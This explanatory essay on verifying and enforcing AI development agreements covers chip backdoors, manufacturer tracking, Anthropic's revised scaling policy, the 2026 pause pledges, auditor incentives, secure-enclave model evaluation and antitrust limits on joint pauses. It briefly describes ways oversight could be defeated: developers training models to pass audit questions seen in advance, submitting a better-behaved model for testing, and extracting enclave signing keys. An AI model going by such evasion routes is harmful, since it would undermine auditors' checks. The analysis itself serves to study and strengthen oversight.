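Manufacturers could register every new chip, and hidden chips would gradually fall behind newer ones, so the problem of hidden chips should be greatest when an agreement begins. But better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so the ceiling would have to be lowered and smaller hidden centres would become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that such an agreement is most likely to fail at finding hidden chips.

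### Fear of backdoors

A government might also suspect another country of building a secret way to spy on its chips or switch them off. People have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and the covert ownership of Crypto AG shows that such suspicions can be justified.

Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the design, explaining each choice, and having rival countries develop it together. If that isn't enough, two blocs could each make a guarantee processor, and the chip would work only when both gave the same answer. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor in its own processor to break the rules. They say the extra cost might rise, for example from 5% to 10%.

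Duplicate processors protect well against permission granted in secret but poorly against sabotage. If a chip locks whenever the two processors' outputs differ, either bloc could stop it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. An approver that had lost its formal veto might regain one in practice this way.

### Opposition from manufacturers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond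 to requests for comment.

Eastland reports that Nvidia later announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American audits. This is strong evidence that tracking is feasible. It is much weaker evidence that flexHEG is feasible, since locating a chip is far easier than checking every calculation it performs. Tracking chips for one government's audits could also make other countries more suspicious of American chips.

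Manufacturers may also resist the full system because it would add to their costs, slow down new designs and require them to open parts of their technology to outsiders. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1–2%, rising to 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if their leaders strongly supported the idea. Using separate parts from another supplier could reduce the need for manufacturers' help, but governments that want the most secure version would have to require it or pay for it.

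## Enforcement among AI developers, auditors and governments

No chip yet enforces an agreement on AI, so any limit on the most capable models depends on the companies that train them (frontier developers), the outsiders those companies let in, and what governments can compel. In 2026 several frontier developers promised to slow down or to admit inspectors. The value of each promise depends on who would notice a breach, who would judge it and who could act on it.

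### The problem of going first

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to define levels of capability in its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with the safety measures each level required. Anthropic had committed to pausing if it lacked those measures, even if it had to do so alone. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

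The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues at more length that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models.

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 4.9%, or 3.9% if one of them pauses. But customers and staff may move to the other four, which may then hurry and become more dangerous. With these figures, the pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rivals' risk by more than about a quarter, to over 1.25% each. That is possible, but nobody has measured it, and the claim that pausing alone backfires is convenient for a company that would rather keep going.

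People disagreed about what Anthropic had given up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that employees had described the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. Both accounts can be true, because the policy bound Anthropic until its board changed it. The board still approves any changes, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board.

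### Commitments that depend on others

Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional commitments, which bind it only if its rivals are in a certain position. They concern models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Two of them can delay its work:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
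- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures before it continues.

A close race between careless companies meets neither condition. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to. The first condition may seldom hold. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

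The second condition requires evidence about every relevant rival. Suppose there are four rivals, all safe, and each has an 80% chance of being able to prove it. The chance that all four can prove it is 41%. If proof from any three were enough, the chance would be 82%, but one careless company could then carry on while the others held back.

Companies could also make conditional commitments to one another. Suppose six developers each name the smallest group, including themselves, in which they would pause, and the answers are 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6. If each signs a promise to pause once that many have signed, all six pause, although none would have gone first. But if one of the two that want a group of six refuses to sign, the other drops out, which leaves four. The company that wanted five then leaves, followed by the one that wanted four and finally the two that wanted three. If the answers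 had been 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the company that wanted six could have refused and the other five would still have paused.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several of them have not ratified it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, criticizes Anthropic for the same weakness in a pledge it made earlier in 2026 to slow down only if every rival did likewise. The post argues that one rival never would, so Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge.

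Chinese developers may be the hardest to include, but American developers might not need to wait for them before slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, their Chinese rivals would also wait six more months for new work to imitate, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and they would matter less if Chinese developers relied less on imitation.

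Every company in such an agreement also needs to know that the others have slowed down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a developer uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. To slow down, it cuts the first share to 19% and raises the second to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year, but they think this would probably not be enough without a more durable policy afterwards.

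An auditor can measure a developer's use of computing power more easily than the safety of its models. The developer can still cheat when it categorizes that use, because an experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

### The promises of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety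 slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be needed and that no company could risk starting one alone.

In September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California responded with a more specific demand. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the developers to immediately negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, and to let third parties verify it. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not regard the framework as a replacement for government action.

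On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI said it would do the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

An embedded evaluator would go further than the outside review already in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer can receive a nearly complete copy, has 30 days to comment and may publish criticism. But Anthropic has to arrange this review only if the trustees request it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out something important. The reviewer also sees only what Anthropic has chosen to write down, while an embedded evaluator could notice a training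 run that no report mentions.

Neither kind of outsider can stop a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trustees must also approve the report. Any of these four parties can therefore reject that argument, which is the excuse a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use, but all four are part of Anthropic's own governance.

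The voluntary White House accord followed on 29 September. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set when they met officials in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to see whether the auditor found anything or what the company did about it.

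Also in September, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, following a summit between the two countries' presidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but each government still investigates its own companies and decides what to admit.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved to safety, security and related work, that more than 100 others were following, and that smaller research projects continued. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI systems could surpass human intelligence.

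Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the new one, and that Anthropic alone would decide when its security was good enough. Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model to make future ones more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Even so, Tech Trenches believed the delay was real because Anthropic had mentioned it in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk exists to protect investors, and it also gives outsiders a better reason to believe Anthropic than any of its safety promises do.

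California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy does not automatically break the law. The maximum fine is also small compared with the $81.3 billion that Anthropic had just raised, according to UA.News.

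| Arrangement | Who detects a breach | Who judges it | Who acts on it | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | Its staff, and sometimes an outside reviewer | Its executives, board and trustees | The same people | None |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | The evaluators advise, and the company decides | The company | None |
| White House accord | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | A committee of the company's board | The company | None |
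| US–China channel | Each government | Each government | Each government | None |
| California's SB 53 | The public, employees and state officials | A court | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

Employees and customers can also impose penalties. In thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done this. This is a mild form of outcasting, in which scarce engineers withhold their labour. It can spread practices that recruits know and care about, but thezvi considers even the best developer's practices badly inadequate, and copying them would not fix that.

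### Private auditors under public law

Amodei concluded in November that only a law could make every developer comply. He had already asked for one in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model. He cited the American aviation regulator as an example, since an aircraft must pass an inspection before it carries passengers. His November proposals would let either government agencies or licensed private organisations run the tests.

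The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who devised the model of two buyers and a seller with Weingast, developed a more thorough version of this with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of some accident. It licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way to achieve it. Every developer must choose a regulator, pay it and obey it. The government checks the results and can revoke a regulator's licence. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators could hire better engineers and revise their methods faster than a ministry can.

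Two Californian bills took up parts of the idea in 2025. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Losing the certificate would have meant losing the defence, and the attorney general could have removed a body that was no longer independent of the industry. The penalty would therefore have been the loss of a benefit instead of a fine. That benefit is most valuable to a company that expects lawsuits, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody able to sue.

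AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, given the public a way to report their misconduct, and restricted them from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited. Enrolment is weaker than a licence because it identifies auditors without establishing that they are competent.

The Decoder describes Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency measures. Anthropic supported all three, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, now considers transparency insufficient.

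The usual objection to private auditors is that they may be lenient to keep their clients. Suppose an auditor has ten clients that each pay the same fee. It will lose one client if it writes a harsh but honest report, but it could lose its licence, and so all ten, if it writes a lenient one. On average, leniency loses it more money only if the chance of losing the licence is more than one in ten. With four clients the chance has to be more than one in four, which matters because there are very few frontier developers. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and warns against teams whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. But Anthropic still selects the reviewers, with the trustees' approval.

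An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how the way auditors are paid affects their reports. Polluting factories there hired and paid their own auditors. In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported that these auditors recorded 7% of plants as breaking the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had someone else repeat some of the measurements, and later added a bonus for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories cut their pollution.

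This is strong evidence that companies should not choose or pay their own auditors. Under the accord, however, each signatory hires its own. Repeat measurements would be harder to adopt for AI, because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that small changes in the wording of a test can change the result significantly, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. Two honest auditors may therefore disagree, which makes it harder to tell when an auditor is being dishonest.

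Enforcement also depends on who has the burden of proof, and Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether beginners could make a biological weapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to provide positive evidence of safety. When the evidence is unclear, the model can go ahead under Righetti's approach but not under Miotti and Wasil's. Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose a treaty under which a network of national institutes would oversee audits and could pause development. Unlike an auditor hired by the developer, an institute would not lose a client by ordering a pause.

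### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Even an honest auditor and an honest developer have reasons to keep some things from each other. A developer that sees the auditor's test questions in advance could train its model to pass, and questions about biological weapons are themselves dangerous. An auditor that receives a copy of the model could leak it or have it stolen.

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The two parties can use one as follows:

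1. They agree on a program that will load the model, put the questions to it and release only the scores. Each side reads the program to make sure that it does nothing else.
2. Each side encrypts its own material. The developer encrypts the model, and the evaluator encrypts the questions.
3. The enclave loads the program, computes its hash and signs the hash with a key built into the chip.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. Only then does it send the enclave the key to its own material.
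5. The program runs, and both sides receive the scores.

This is a 2-of-2 threshold. If the developer changes one line of the program, the hash no longer matches and the evaluator withholds its key. As with any rule that requires unanimity, either side can also stall, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to find fault with the program. To discourage this, a law could treat an unjustified refusal as a failed test.

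OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used a small public model and public biology questions in place of real secrets. The test ran as intended and showed that the steps work together, but it did not show that an enclave can protect a model worth billions of dollars from a determined attacker.

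In 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from enclaves on modern processors, using physical access to the computer's memory and equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pose as an enclave and read whatever the other side sends it. An attacker with physical access may well be the machine's owner. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because they rely on the keys it installs. A sensible precaution is to put the machine in a building that neither party controls, with guards who answer to both.

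The developer might also submit a better-behaved model than the one it sells. The enclave can sign a hash of the model it tested, but somebody has to check that the model running in the company's data centres has the same hash. An embedded evaluator could do this, so the two methods are more useful together.

### When joint restraint looks like a cartel

If several auditors, or one that everybody trusts, found that a new model was dangerous, all developers could pause the work in question until it was safe to resume. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways to arrange this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement in advance. They could share a single auditor and all pause if any one model fails its tests. Or a law could require them to test and pause. A shared auditor makes it difficult for a developer to hide a bad result,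 but one mistaken result would also stop every developer. If five safe models each have a 5% chance of failing by accident, there is a 23% chance that everybody pauses unnecessarily.

Alaga and Schuett regard competition law as a particular obstacle. The American Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a joint refusal to build or sell something. Worthy aims are a poor defence. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had together refused to supply shops that sold copies of their work. In 1978 it struck down a ban on competitive bidding by engineers, who had argued that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that anyone who thinks an industry is better off without competition should make that case to Congress, which can grant an exemption.

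The legal risk therefore depends on the form of the arrangement. A developer may delay its own model, as Anthropic did, and a rival may independently decide to do the same. Browser makers offer a precedent, since each reads the same public evidence and decides for itself whether to drop a certificate authority. Companies may also lobby together for a law, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. The risk is greater if developers negotiate a shared date for resuming training, or agree not to supply a company that refuses to join. The joint framework that Bores and colleagues asked for could come close to this, and a statement by five state legislators does not protect anyone from a federal antitrust case.

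Critics of a joint pause also object on economic grounds. Training a leading model is very expensive. If every developer stops at once, they all save that money and can keep selling their existing models without worrying that a rival will release a better one. Safety rules may also require an audit that a small company trying to catch up cannot afford. The agreement could then protect the largest developers' profits from competition, as a minimum price does for a cartel.

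Larsen and Dean's plan differs from a price-fixing cartel, which raises prices by selling less. It would move computing power from research to customers, which should make existing models cheaper and more plentiful. ChinaTalk also expects the American developers to lose money by slowing down. But customers would still wait longer for better models, a loss even if today's models become cheaper. That loss is worth accepting only if the danger is real, and companies that benefit from the delay should not be the ones to decide whether it is.

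A government can make that decision for them. Under the Defense Production Act, American officials can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, which give members a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. For a pause in AI development, officials could add an expiry date, publish the terms, admit any developer that meets them, and have the auditors report to the government instead of to the members. They should also keep prices and sales plans out of the talks, because weekly meetings to compare training schedules will give companies many opportunities to discuss both.
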